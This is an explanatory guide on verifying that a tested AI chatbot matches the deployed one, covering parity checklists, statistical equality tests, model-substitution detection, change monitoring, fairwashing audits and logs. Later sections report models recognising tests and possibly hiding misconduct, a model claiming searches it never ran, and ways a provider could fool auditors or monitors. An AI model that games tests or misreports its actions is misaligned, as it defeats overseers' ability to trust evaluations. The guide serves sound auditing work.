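The nonprofit's reply is stronger than Anthropic's objection because it rests on a measurement, while the objection is about what may have happened. But how much weight "comparable" deserves depends on how many questions the testers asked, and they were checking their own method. Wang and colleagues found that consumer interfaces scored lower on average than the API, which counts against assuming that the product does better. Their results don't settle this case, because they turned web search off or told the model not to use it, and answers about registration deadlines may depend on web search.

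Meta made a similar objection in February 2024, when testers found that its Llama 2 model gave voters false information. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta pointed out that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not the product the public used, Meta AI. It also ran the same prompts on Meta AI and said most answers sent users to state election authorities. Rerunning the prompts is a better response than pointing out that the two systems might differ, though outsiders also need to see the answers. Before testing starts, the evaluator can ask the bank which safeguards its copy lacks, so that the answer cannot look like an excuse for bad results.

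### Load, routing and three faults at Anthropic

Some faults occur only when a service handles many customers at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. In one, which began on 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a coming version with a much longer input limit. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its servers, increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

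At its worst, misrouting affected about one in six Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own API. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If a deployer had run its live service on Anthropic's API and its staging copy on Google's platform, tests on the copy would almost certainly have missed the fault.

Routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. An evaluator who sent 300 questions in separate conversations in early August would have had a 91% chance of getting at least one misrouted answer. The expected number was only two or three, though, too few to stand out from ordinary mistakes. If the evaluator had asked all 300 questions in one long conversation, the answers would probably have been nearly all normal or nearly all degraded.

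The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally inserted stray characters, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the model's most probable next word, but only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Batch sizes commonly vary with traffic, so a staging copy with one user may never reach the sizes that trigger such a fault.

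Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases all failed to catch the degradation. Anthropic wrote that this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Its remedies include making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on its production systems. Since a developer with full access to its own servers needed to test in production, a bank is unlikely to find this kind of fault by testing a staging copy.

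### Tests at Changi Airport, Fourtitude and Singapore Airlines

Two firms tested AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions for Changi Airport Group, as part of the Singapore pilot. One of them, PRISM Eval of Paris, sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts to what the AI Verify Foundation describes as a secure staging environment that replicated the production set-up. PRISM's software wrote a prompt, scored the reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and refined the prompt. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The airport group and PRISM each spent about 50 hours on the work, not counting the week for the connecting software.

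PRISM reported the average number of steps an attack took, which helps an evaluator judge how results from a copy apply to the live service. If a forged notice works on the copy only after 200 attempts and the live chatbot locks an account after 20, the danger to the live service is smaller than the copy's success rate suggests. Midway through the pilot, PRISM upgraded its own platform and had to adjust its scripts to finish the remaining categories. The tester's software needs to stay on a fixed version, just as the chatbot does, because otherwise a difference between two categories may come from the upgrade.

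The second firm, Guardrails AI, worked in a sandbox that mirrored the production configuration and held a snapshot of the live knowledge base. It ran about 100 simulated conversations on each topic, with temporarily raised rate limits. The firm based its questions on the snapshot, and an automated judge compared the chatbot's answers with it to find invented facts. This is a sensible way to check whether a chatbot sticks to its sources, but it can't detect errors in those sources. If the snapshot listed an airline's old terminal, the chatbot would repeat the error and the judge would pass it. The case study does not describe how anyone checked that the sandbox configuration and the snapshot matched production.

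The source does not state which instance of Fourtitude's chatbot the tester, AIDX, used. The "production environment" in which AIDX ran its tests was its own platform, from which it reached the chatbot through an API. AIDX sent 68 questions from Fourtitude on cultural, racial, religious and general safety topics, then applied ten attack methods to each to produce 680 more. It also ran the same cases on the underlying model alone, to measure how much protection the application added. The AI Verify Foundation reports an improvement but disguises the published figures.

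Fourtitude sells this chatbot to organisations that each supply their own input filter policies and knowledge base. AIDX's results apply most directly to the configuration of whichever instance it tested. A bank that bought the product would have to test again with its own policies and documents.

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* covers a search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website but does not state whether the firm tested the live assistant or a copy. The test used 2,800 questions, about two-thirds of them wholly synthetic. The rest were questions from the airline's internal tests, varied with misspellings and synonyms.

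Resaro used one language model to split each answer and its reference answer into separate claims, and another to compare them. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that appear in the answer. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the bank's chatbot made four claims about a fee, and three of them matched claims in a reference containing five, precision would be 0.75, recall 0.6 and F1 about 0.67. The missing claims could include an exception that costs a customer money, so an evaluator should look at recall separately.

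To find the cause of weak answers, Resaro also measured whether the assistant had retrieved the right documents and whether its claims came from them. These measures require the retrieved documents, so Resaro must have had more access to the assistant than an ordinary visitor has. Resaro left repeated runs of each question to future work, so the published method could not distinguish questions the assistant always got wrong from those it sometimes got wrong.

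### A parity checklist for the bank

An evaluator can record the differences between the copy and the live service in a checklist before testing starts. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Live chatbot | Copy | Effect on a test of the fee claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fixed, dated release | Whatever release is newest | The model may change during the test |
| Model settings | Low reasoning effort | Same | None expected |
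| System prompt | Version 41 | Version 41 | None expected |
| Filters | Input and output filters on | Output filter off | Misses exceptions that the output filter deletes |
| Fee table and help pages | This quarter's | Last quarter's | Makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart |
| Tools | Real balance and card systems | Stand-ins that reply instantly | Hides errors after slow or stale replies |
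| Customer history | Years of accounts and past chats | 500 invented customers, no past chats | Misses errors in resumed conversations |
| Load | One million conversations a month | The evaluator alone | Misses faults that appear under traffic |
| Routing | Two cloud platforms | One of the two | Misses faults on the other platform |
| Region and language | Two languages | One | No evidence about the other language |
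| Rate limit | 30 messages an hour per customer | None | Makes repeated attacks look easier |
| Way in | The bank's app | API | Misses text that the app cuts off |

The fee table is the most urgent mismatch. Suppose 120 of 3,000 test questions concern charges that changed this quarter, and the copy answers them from the old table. If the evaluator grades those answers against the current table, nearly all 120 will count as failures, but the bank's claim allows at most about three. Grading against the old table can pass all 120, even if the live chatbot often gets the new charges wrong. Loading the current table into the copy solves both problems.

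The bank can also easily fix the model version, turn on the output filter and add the second language. For attack tests, the evaluator can leave the rate limit off and report how many attempts each attack needed. Reproducing load, routing and real customer history would mean building something close to a second live service, so the evaluator has to look for faults that depend on them in logs or in production, or exclude those faults from the finding.

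Even if the checklist's staging and production columns match, the two systems may give different answers, so evaluators also need to test statistically whether they behave the same. A model may also respond differently to 500 obviously invented customers than to real ones. The evaluator should fill in the checklist again on the last day of testing, since the bank may have changed the live chatbot in the meantime.

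## Checking that the tested instance matches the deployed system

The parity checklist records what the bank knows about its copy and its live chatbot. The evaluator can also compare the two systems' answers to find differences that nobody wrote down.

Such differences may arise because someone updated the live chatbot and forgot the copy, because the bank or its model supplier is deliberately showing the evaluator a different system from the one customers use, or because the model has detected the test. A forgotten update and a deception can produce the same statistical result, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart. A model that reacts to the test may show no difference at all, because if the evaluator sends the same artificial questions to both instances, it can recognise them and respond with equal care in each.

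### Comparing two sets of answers

Matching answers one by one does not work, because a model's wording varies from run to run, and turning off that randomness does not fully solve the problem. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared commercial API services with the same open models running on their own machines. Although each model always chose its most probable next word, the outputs did not match exactly on any of the 100 questions, probably because of small differences in the hardware and software running the models.

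The evaluator can instead send each question to both instances many times and ask whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed this comparison for language model APIs. For the bank, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator chooses 25 questions and sends each one ten times to the copy and ten times to the live chatbot.
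2. For any two answers to the same question, software counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Two answers that agree at 14 positions have a similarity of 14.
3. The software averages this similarity over pairs of answers from the copy, over pairs from the live chatbot, and over mixed pairs. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the copy average plus the live average minus twice the mixed average.
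4. The software shuffles the answers randomly between the two sets and recomputes the statistic, 1,000 times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

If both sets come from one source, mixed pairs are as similar as any others and the statistic is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 14 within the copy's set, 16 within the live chatbot's and 11 for mixed pairs. The statistic is then 14 + 16 − (2 × 11) = 8. If only 12 of the 1,000 shuffles reach 8, the p-value is 0.012. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the evaluator concludes that the instances differ.

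Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia paragraph. They added watermarks or applied quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's power, or chance of detecting a real difference, had a median of 77.4%. Power was much lower for the mildest quantization. The test always detected a swap to a different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where power could fall to about 75%.

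Tests in summer 2024 covered 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. An endpoint is an address at which a company serves a particular model. Eleven of them gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did.

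A statistical difference between two endpoints does not necessarily mean that one performs worse. On a set of coding problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. For the bank, a low p-value is a reason to look for the cause of the difference, but it does not show that the live chatbot misstates more fees than the copy.

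The bank's test needs 250 messages to the live chatbot. One customer account, limited to 30 messages an hour, could send them in a little over eight hours. The evaluator should first compare two batches of answers from the live chatbot. If those differ, the method itself is creating differences, perhaps because one batch went out at a busy time. The evaluator should also remove anything the app adds to an answer. Since the software compares tokens position by position, an opening such as "Hello Maria" shifts every later token and makes identical answers look different.

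### Differences the comparison misses

A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that the two instances match. A test with 77% power misses nearly one real difference in four.

Comparing a few hundred answers from the copy and the live chatbot is an especially poor way to find differences in rare behaviour. Suppose the copy misstates a fee in one conversation in 1,000 and the live chatbot in two. The bank's claim is then false for its customers, but 250 answers from each instance would contain, on average, 0.25 wrong answers from the copy and 0.5 from the live chatbot. To have an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart, the evaluator would have to grade about 23,500 answers from each. Collecting the live chatbot's answers through one customer account would take more than a month. A comparison of a few hundred answers therefore supports using the copy to study common behaviour, but provides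 very little evidence about how often rare failures happen.

The result also applies only to the prompts the evaluator sent. Gao and colleagues found more mismatched endpoints with coding and general instruction prompts than with Wikipedia paragraphs. In the bank's case, a copy with a stand-in for the card system could pass a comparison that used only fee questions. The prompts need to make the chatbot use each tool, retrieve from each part of the help pages and trigger each filter. If the evaluator has traces from both instances, comparing the tool calls as well as the text would show differences that don't appear in the final answers.

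Mixtures are also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that answers some requests with a quantized version of the promised model and the rest with the real one. When the quantized version handled 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance. The routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 initially affected only 0.8% of requests.

### Which model is answering

Because the bank rents its model, the evaluator must also check whether the supplier is serving the model named in the contract. A supplier may save money by using a smaller or quantized model, or redirect requests to another model when demand is high.

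Evidence of outright substitution comes mostly from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three of them with the official services and found widespread differences in behaviour, along with signs of false claims about the model at some endpoints. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 24 reseller endpoints in which 45.8% failed, including one that advertised GPT-5 and appeared to run the much smaller GLM-4-9B. These figures are weak evidence about what a bank gets when it buys directly from a developer. The 11 mismatched Llama endpoints are closer to the bank's situation because they belonged to established companies, but quantization or different settings could explain those mismatches without any intent to deceive.

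An honest provider can fail a text comparison because, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, providers choose their own randomness settings, default system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference set-up will mistake some of those choices for model substitution. One remedy is to accept several legitimate set-ups. Gao and colleagues, for example, counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision weights.

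Another approach is to test something that the prompt barely affects. The AgentProv test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. It repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations. Models have stable preferences, and the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. When an honest provider added its own system prompt, the AgentProv test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues.

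A changed system prompt affects customers as much as a changed model does, so the bank's evaluator wants a text comparison that is sensitive to either. If the text comparison shows a difference and the tool-choice test does not, the model is probably the same, and the evaluator can look for the change in the prompt, settings or data.

For partial substitution, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask an endpoint for random digits or coin flips. Language models are biased at this in characteristic ways, so a set of replies acts as a fingerprint. If *a* is the share of the genuine model's replies that look untypical, *q* the same share for the substitute, and *f* the share observed at the endpoint, the proportion of requests going to the substitute is about

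(*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

With invented values of 2%, 52% and 17%, that gives 15/50, or 30%. In tests where the substitute handled 30% of requests, the method detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised a false alarm in 1.7% of cases with no substitution. These results cover only pairs of models that were distinguishable enough to begin with.

The bank's chatbot would probably refuse to flip coins, because its instructions restrict it to banking. The evaluator would have to send such questions straight to the supplier's API, using the bank's key, and a dishonest supplier could spot them there. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

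### Watching for changes during the evaluation

An instance that matches the deployed system on the first day of an evaluation may no longer match it by the last. Repeating the full comparison every hour would cost about $146 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and researchers have since found much cheaper ways to detect model changes.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back, along with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but their averages are stable, so a sustained shift means that something has changed. The method could detect a single step of further training. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without these probabilities. They search for "border inputs",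 prompts on which two possible first tokens are so nearly tied that the model still alternates between them with randomness at its minimum. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which it always gives the same token.

| | Probability tracking (2025) | Border inputs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the API must return | Probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints on a large gateway did | Text only; 78% of endpoints tried had a usable prompt |
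| Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | About $2.20 |
| Endpoints watched | 189, for over four months | 53, for 23 days |
| Changes found | 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints | Lasting changes at 8 endpoints |

The 2025 results amount to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about a 6% chance of a change during a four-week evaluation. In the 2026 sample, 15% of endpoints changed in just over three weeks. The risk depends heavily on the supplier, since the 2025 study found no change at any of 19 OpenAI endpoints. Providers have rarely confirmed the changes that researchers detected. In 2025, two providers told the researchers that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. In 2026, one company's public changelog confirmed a detected change. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

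With a daily check of this kind, the bank could test whether the supplier is keeping to the pinned version. An alarm does not identify the cause, and because the check covers only the first token, it can miss a change that affects just the length of answers. It also runs against the model alone, so it would not detect a new fee table. A supplier that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompt and replay old replies, though Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught would damage the supplier more than admitting the change.

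### A different version for the auditor

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator has some access to the live system. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an evaluator who can reach only an interface built for auditors can be deceived. A company that sees the auditor's questions and knows what the auditor is measuring can return any set of answers that passes. The auditor sees only those answers, so asking more questions will not reveal whether they differ from the deployed system's.

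An auditor can check whether the tested system matches the deployed one by comparing its outputs with a second source that the company does not control, such as the public interface. In one simulation, researchers trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000. It gave women a positive prediction at 24% of the rate for men, well short of a legal benchmark of 80%. The simulated company then changed 32% of women's negative results to positive, but only in the audit interface, which was enough to meet the benchmark. An auditor who compared 127 of 750 queries with the public interface had a 70% chance of catching this, and one who compared about 340 caught it every time.

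The public interface did not show anyone's gender, so the auditor inferred it from first names, correctly 94.2% of the time. Some apparent mismatches would therefore occur even if the company were honest, and the auditor should raise an alarm only when there are more than those errors explain. The company must not supply the error rate, because a company hiding manipulation would overstate it to make the extra mismatches look normal. The bank's evaluator should likewise measure how much two batches of live answers differ, instead of accepting the bank's word that the app and the copy "usually vary a bit".

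Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found mismatches between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising systems. Neither example proves that the discrepancies were intentional, since faulty software can produce the same pattern.

A developer can also openly submit a special version and leave people to assume that it is the ordinary one. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The version that ranked second was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model that anyone could download. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena said that the company should have made it clearer. The downloadable model placed 32nd when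 LMArena added it.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an older parallel. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed its laboratory tests. The following year the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only then. More laboratory tests would have given the same clean result. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the scandal alongside a 1990s dispute in which the software firm Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of gaming its CaffeineMark benchmark.

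An evaluator can look for differences between the tested chatbot and the live one with little effort by asking the live one some of the same questions from an ordinary customer account that the bank cannot link to the evaluation. This is a form of testing in production, which raises its own legal and safety questions.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect emissions tests. A language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes many of them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two measurements. Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell a test from real use when asked. Unprompted awareness is how often it mentions being tested without being asked, in its answers or written reasoning.

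Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test gives much higher rates than counting how often its reasoning mentions a test unprompted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured both at OpenAI, where they work, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When they showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, gave most tests away. The model's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment unprompted in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations and in 0.018% of real conversations.

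They also built tests from real ChatGPT conversations by removing identifying details, cutting each conversation off after a user's message and having a model write the next reply. Models found these much harder to recognise as tests, and on each measure of awareness the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

The replayed conversations also predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release, generally to within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and production. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would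 have been about 2.5-fold. This is direct evidence that a realistic environment can matter more than up-to-date questions.

The bank could give its evaluator the openings of real conversations, with personal details removed, to replay on the copy. The tests would then be harder to recognise and would include the half-sentences and old account types that invented questions leave out. The copy's simulated tools could also be made more realistic. In OpenAI's coding tests, one model simulated the tools' replies, and another tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the first model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool replies and read-only network services.

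An evaluator without any of the bank's conversations could start from a public collection. Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, a set of volunteers' conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with recent production data. Neither source helps much with very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

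### Whether awareness changes the answers

A model can recognise a test and still answer as it otherwise would. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight models. Adding statements such as "this is a test" to the models' written reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the answers. If that holds generally, a model's remarks about being tested are a poor reason to discard a result.

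In other research in the same review, adding or removing such reasoning did change how often models took actions they hid from their users. Another group altered models' internal signals for test awareness, which shifted their safety-related behaviour by amounts and in directions that varied between models. The findings may be compatible, because a model has more reason to hide misconduct during a test than to change an ordinary answer. Because the direction varies, an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction here either.

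Counting a model's remarks about being tested does not settle whether it recognises the test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a scoring guide that gives 10 out of 10 when a model states, unprompted and with reasons, that it is in a safety test, so a model that recognises the test silently would score low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined represent the difference between tests and real use internally, at some of their layers. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model spoke of being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

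For the bank's claim about fees, the chatbot's awareness of being tested is probably a smaller concern than an outdated fee table. Customers ask about cash withdrawals every day, and the model has no obvious reason to answer worse when it believes nobody is checking. The risk is greater for the forged-notice attacks, which look like tests. The evaluator can check by sending the same attacks from "Test User 4" and from an invented customer with a plausible name, history and typing style. If the chatbot resists the attacks from "Test User 4" but falls for those from the invented customer, the evaluator should base the finding on the invented customer's results. The Security Institute's case study warns that realism has limits in high-stakes scenarios, because a model can reasonably suspect a test when nobody has yet deployed it in that kind of situation.

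### Proving what is running

Comparisons of answers give only statistical evidence. The alternative is for the deployer to prove which software is running.

The simplest method is a signed configuration record. Software computes a hash of each file that shapes the chatbot's behaviour, such as the system prompt, the filter settings and the fee table. A hash is a short string that changes if any character in the file changes. The bank signs one list of hashes for the live chatbot and one for the copy, and the evaluator compares the two without reading the files. This takes little effort and quickly exposes accidental differences. It protects only weakly against deception, because the signature proves only that the bank issued the list. The bank could sign accurate hashes of files that its live chatbot does not use.

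Hardware attestation addresses that weakness. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that protects programs and data even from the machine's operator. The processor hashes the software and model weights it loads, then signs the hash with a key installed by the chip's manufacturer. An evaluator who knows the correct hash for the promised model can check that this model is running. The evaluator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company that runs the service.

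Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, less than 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, or 16%, which a customer would not notice. With a single request, output fell by 15%. These figures are for one small model in 2025, and a model spread across many processors could slow down more.

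Getting providers to adopt attestation is the larger obstacle. Cai and colleagues note that a provider has to install suitable hardware, offer the attestation service and publish trustworthy hashes, which is difficult unless the serving software is open source. The bank can't do this for a model it rents, so it would depend on the developer. The bank could seal its own part of the application, including the prompt and filters, but it would need a new hash for every legitimate update to the fee table.

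Methods that need less trust in hardware have their own drawbacks. *DiFR* (2025) describes checking a provider's output against a reference model that uses the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. This method can compare individual tokens, whereas other tests compare whole distributions, but it requires control of the seed and a reference copy of the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that producing one took several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for a chatbot.

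In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues judged that sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs must both become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Brundage and colleagues similarly concluded that month that the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company they are auditing. Even reliable attestation would not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model with a verified identity can still recognise a test.

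## Working from exported outputs and logs

Records of real conversations come from the live chatbot, so an evaluator who grades them does not have to prove that a copy matches production. The uncertainty is instead about the exported file, because somebody chose which records to include, the logging software may have lost some, and the bank probably removed personal details before handing it over.

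### What the file may contain

The bank may offer to run 3,000 questions written by the evaluator through the chatbot and return the answers. The evaluator then controls the questions but not the run. Suppose the chatbot gets a certain fee wrong one time in five, and the bank runs each question three times and keeps the best answer. The error would appear in 0.8% of the returned answers about that fee instead of 20%. To check for this, the evaluator can ask for the records of every run, with times and version numbers, and compare the number of recorded runs with the model developer's bill for that day.

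An evaluator can estimate the failure rate from a sample of real conversations. The quality of the estimate depends on how the sample is selected, so the evaluator should select it. Full raw logs make this possible, and they include conversations that ended in an error or a time-out, which a file of questions and answers may lack. Traces also record the steps between a question and its answer.

The word "logs" in an agreement leaves open which of these the evaluator will get, so it is safer to request fields by name. For the bank's claim about fees, the useful ones are these:

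| Field | What the evaluator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Customer's message and chatbot's answer | Whether the answer states the fee correctly |
| Date and time | Which fee table was in force, and whether whole hours are missing |
| Account type | Which line of the fee table applies |
| Conversation identifier and message number | Whether messages are missing from the middle of a conversation |
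| Model, prompt and filter versions | Whether the failure belongs to the version now in use |
| Passages retrieved | Whether the model had the right fee in front of it |
| Tool calls and replies | Whether the chatbot did what it told the customer it had done |
| Answer before and after filtering | Whether the model or the filter left out an exception |
| Errors, time-outs and transfers to staff | How many conversations ended without an answer |

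Evaluators can easily overlook the model's answer before filtering. If the log keeps only what the customer saw, they cannot tell whether the model omitted an exception or a filter deleted it. Where staff check an AI system's output before anyone uses it, the AI Verify Foundation also suggests looking at how often they ignore or overrule it. That record takes no extra work to produce and shows which answers are suspect.

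### Facts and recommendations at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises the reports from a patient's colonoscopy and tissue tests and recommends when the patient should return for another examination. A language model extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and applies American guidelines to them. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source metric. Such metrics may weight every claim in the source equally, although a wrong polyp count can make a whole summary useless.

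AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested the application's facts and recommendation separately during the Singapore pilot. Specialists had already written down the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports. One script compared the application's eight facts with theirs, and another compared the recommendations. SoftServe turned the guidelines into ordinary program code to check whether the application's recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. It also checked for contradictions, such as a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) that still listed the size of the largest one. The exercise took the two teams about 30 hours.

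Some recommendations were right even though the application had got a fact wrong. Several criteria can lead to the same advice, so an error in one of them may not change the result. A test of the final text alone would have passed those cases, but the same error could produce dangerous advice for another patient. The bank's chatbot could make an equivalent mistake by retrieving last year's fee table for a charge that has not changed since, and its answer would become wrong once the bank raised the charge.

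Separate tests are also stricter. If an application extracted each of eight facts correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all eight right in only 85% of reports.

The method has weak points. The hospital had to alter its prompt slightly to make the application list the eight facts in a fixed format, so SoftServe tested a close variant of the application in use. SoftServe's code did not handle a few unusual cases, which caused some of the disagreements. Nobody ran the planned check for contradictions in the specialists' own labels. Even if all 100 reports had been free of errors, the test would have ruled out only error rates above about 3%. SoftServe itself concluded that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real ones.

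SoftServe recommended that the application quote the source passage for each fact so that a reviewer could check it quickly. The bank could easily adopt this by logging the line of the fee table that the chatbot used for each fee it states.

### What logs cannot show

If no customer has ever pasted a forged fee notice into the chat, a year of clean logs is evidence only that the trick has been rare so far, not that it would fail. It could become common within a day if somebody posted instructions online.

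Some messages never reach the log because a firewall, a rate limiter or the bank's input filter may reject them before the chatbot's software records them. If the filter does this, the evaluator cannot find out how many customers with ordinary questions it turned away. Testers at Changi Airport measured the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered, which was possible only because they could see the refusals.

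The record also ends when the customer closes the chat. A customer who reads that cash withdrawals abroad cost 1%, when they cost 3%, might take out €2,000 and pay €60 instead of the expected €20. Refunds and complaints show this harm only for customers who noticed the charge and remembered where the wrong figure came from.

Finally, a log describes the version that was running at the time. If the bank changed its model on 15 March, the conversations from the first half of the month came from the old version. Replaying the old questions on a staging copy shows how the new version would answer, but only one reply at a time. The customer's second message responded to the old version's first answer, and might have been different if that answer had been better.

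### Drawing the sample

For the bank's claim, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. The evaluator and the bank define the period and the population, for example every conversation that a customer began in the app in March. They decide whether to count abandoned chats, both languages, and conversations that customers later deleted. They exclude the bank's own test traffic.
2. The bank sends a list of every conversation's identifier and start time, without any text.
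3. The evaluator checks the list for completeness.
4. The evaluator chooses a random seed and uses it to draw the sample. The bank cannot have arranged the list to suit a seed that did not exist when it sent the list.
5. The bank exports the chosen conversations and removes personal details from them.
6. Reviewers label each conversation as a failure or not, using a written rule and the fee table in force that day. Two reviewers label some of the same conversations independently, and a fee specialist settles their disagreements.
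7. The evaluator estimates the failure rate and its margin of error.

The bank may not find every conversation on the evaluator's list, and it should not replace the missing ones with others, because that would hide the gap. If it cannot find 60 of 3,000 conversations and none of the other 2,940 contains a misstated fee, the failure rate in the sample could still be as high as 2%, which is 20 times the limit in the bank's claim. The evaluator should report how many are missing and ask the bank why, since a fault that deletes records at random is far less worrying than one that deletes long or angry conversations.

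### Checking completeness

An incomplete log looks the same as a complete one, so the evaluator needs a count from a source the bank doesn't control, such as the model developer's bill. Suppose the March log holds one million conversations with four messages each, and the chatbot calls the model twice per message, once to work out a search query and once to write the answer. The developer should have billed eight million calls. If it billed 8.4 million, the extra 400,000 may be automatic retries, tests on the staging copy, or 50,000 conversations missing from the log. A daily breakdown helps distinguish these, because an outage in the logging software would put most of the gap on one or two days. If the log omits messages that a filter blocked, the bill won't show the gap, because those messages never reached the model.

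The evaluator can also plant conversations by chatting from ordinary customer accounts that the bank cannot link to the evaluation, recording the times and contents, and later looking for those chats in the bank's list. The formula for the number of test cases works here too, with lost conversations in place of wrong answers. If the log loses 5% of conversations at random, the chance that 59 planted conversations all appear is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If all 59 appear, the evaluator can rule out a loss above 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a loss above 1% takes 299 planted conversations.

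Even a 5% loss would be 50,000 conversations a month. The bank's claim allows fewer than 1,000 bad ones, and all of them could be among the missing. Planting 59 conversations is a good test for a broken logging system, but it provides little protection against a bank that deletes its failures. Varying the planted conversations helps somewhat, and they should include some that are long, some in the second language, some that trip a filter, and some in which the customer complains about a wrong fee and asks for a person. If the software moves a conversation to another database when staff take over, those complaints may be missing from the export by accident.

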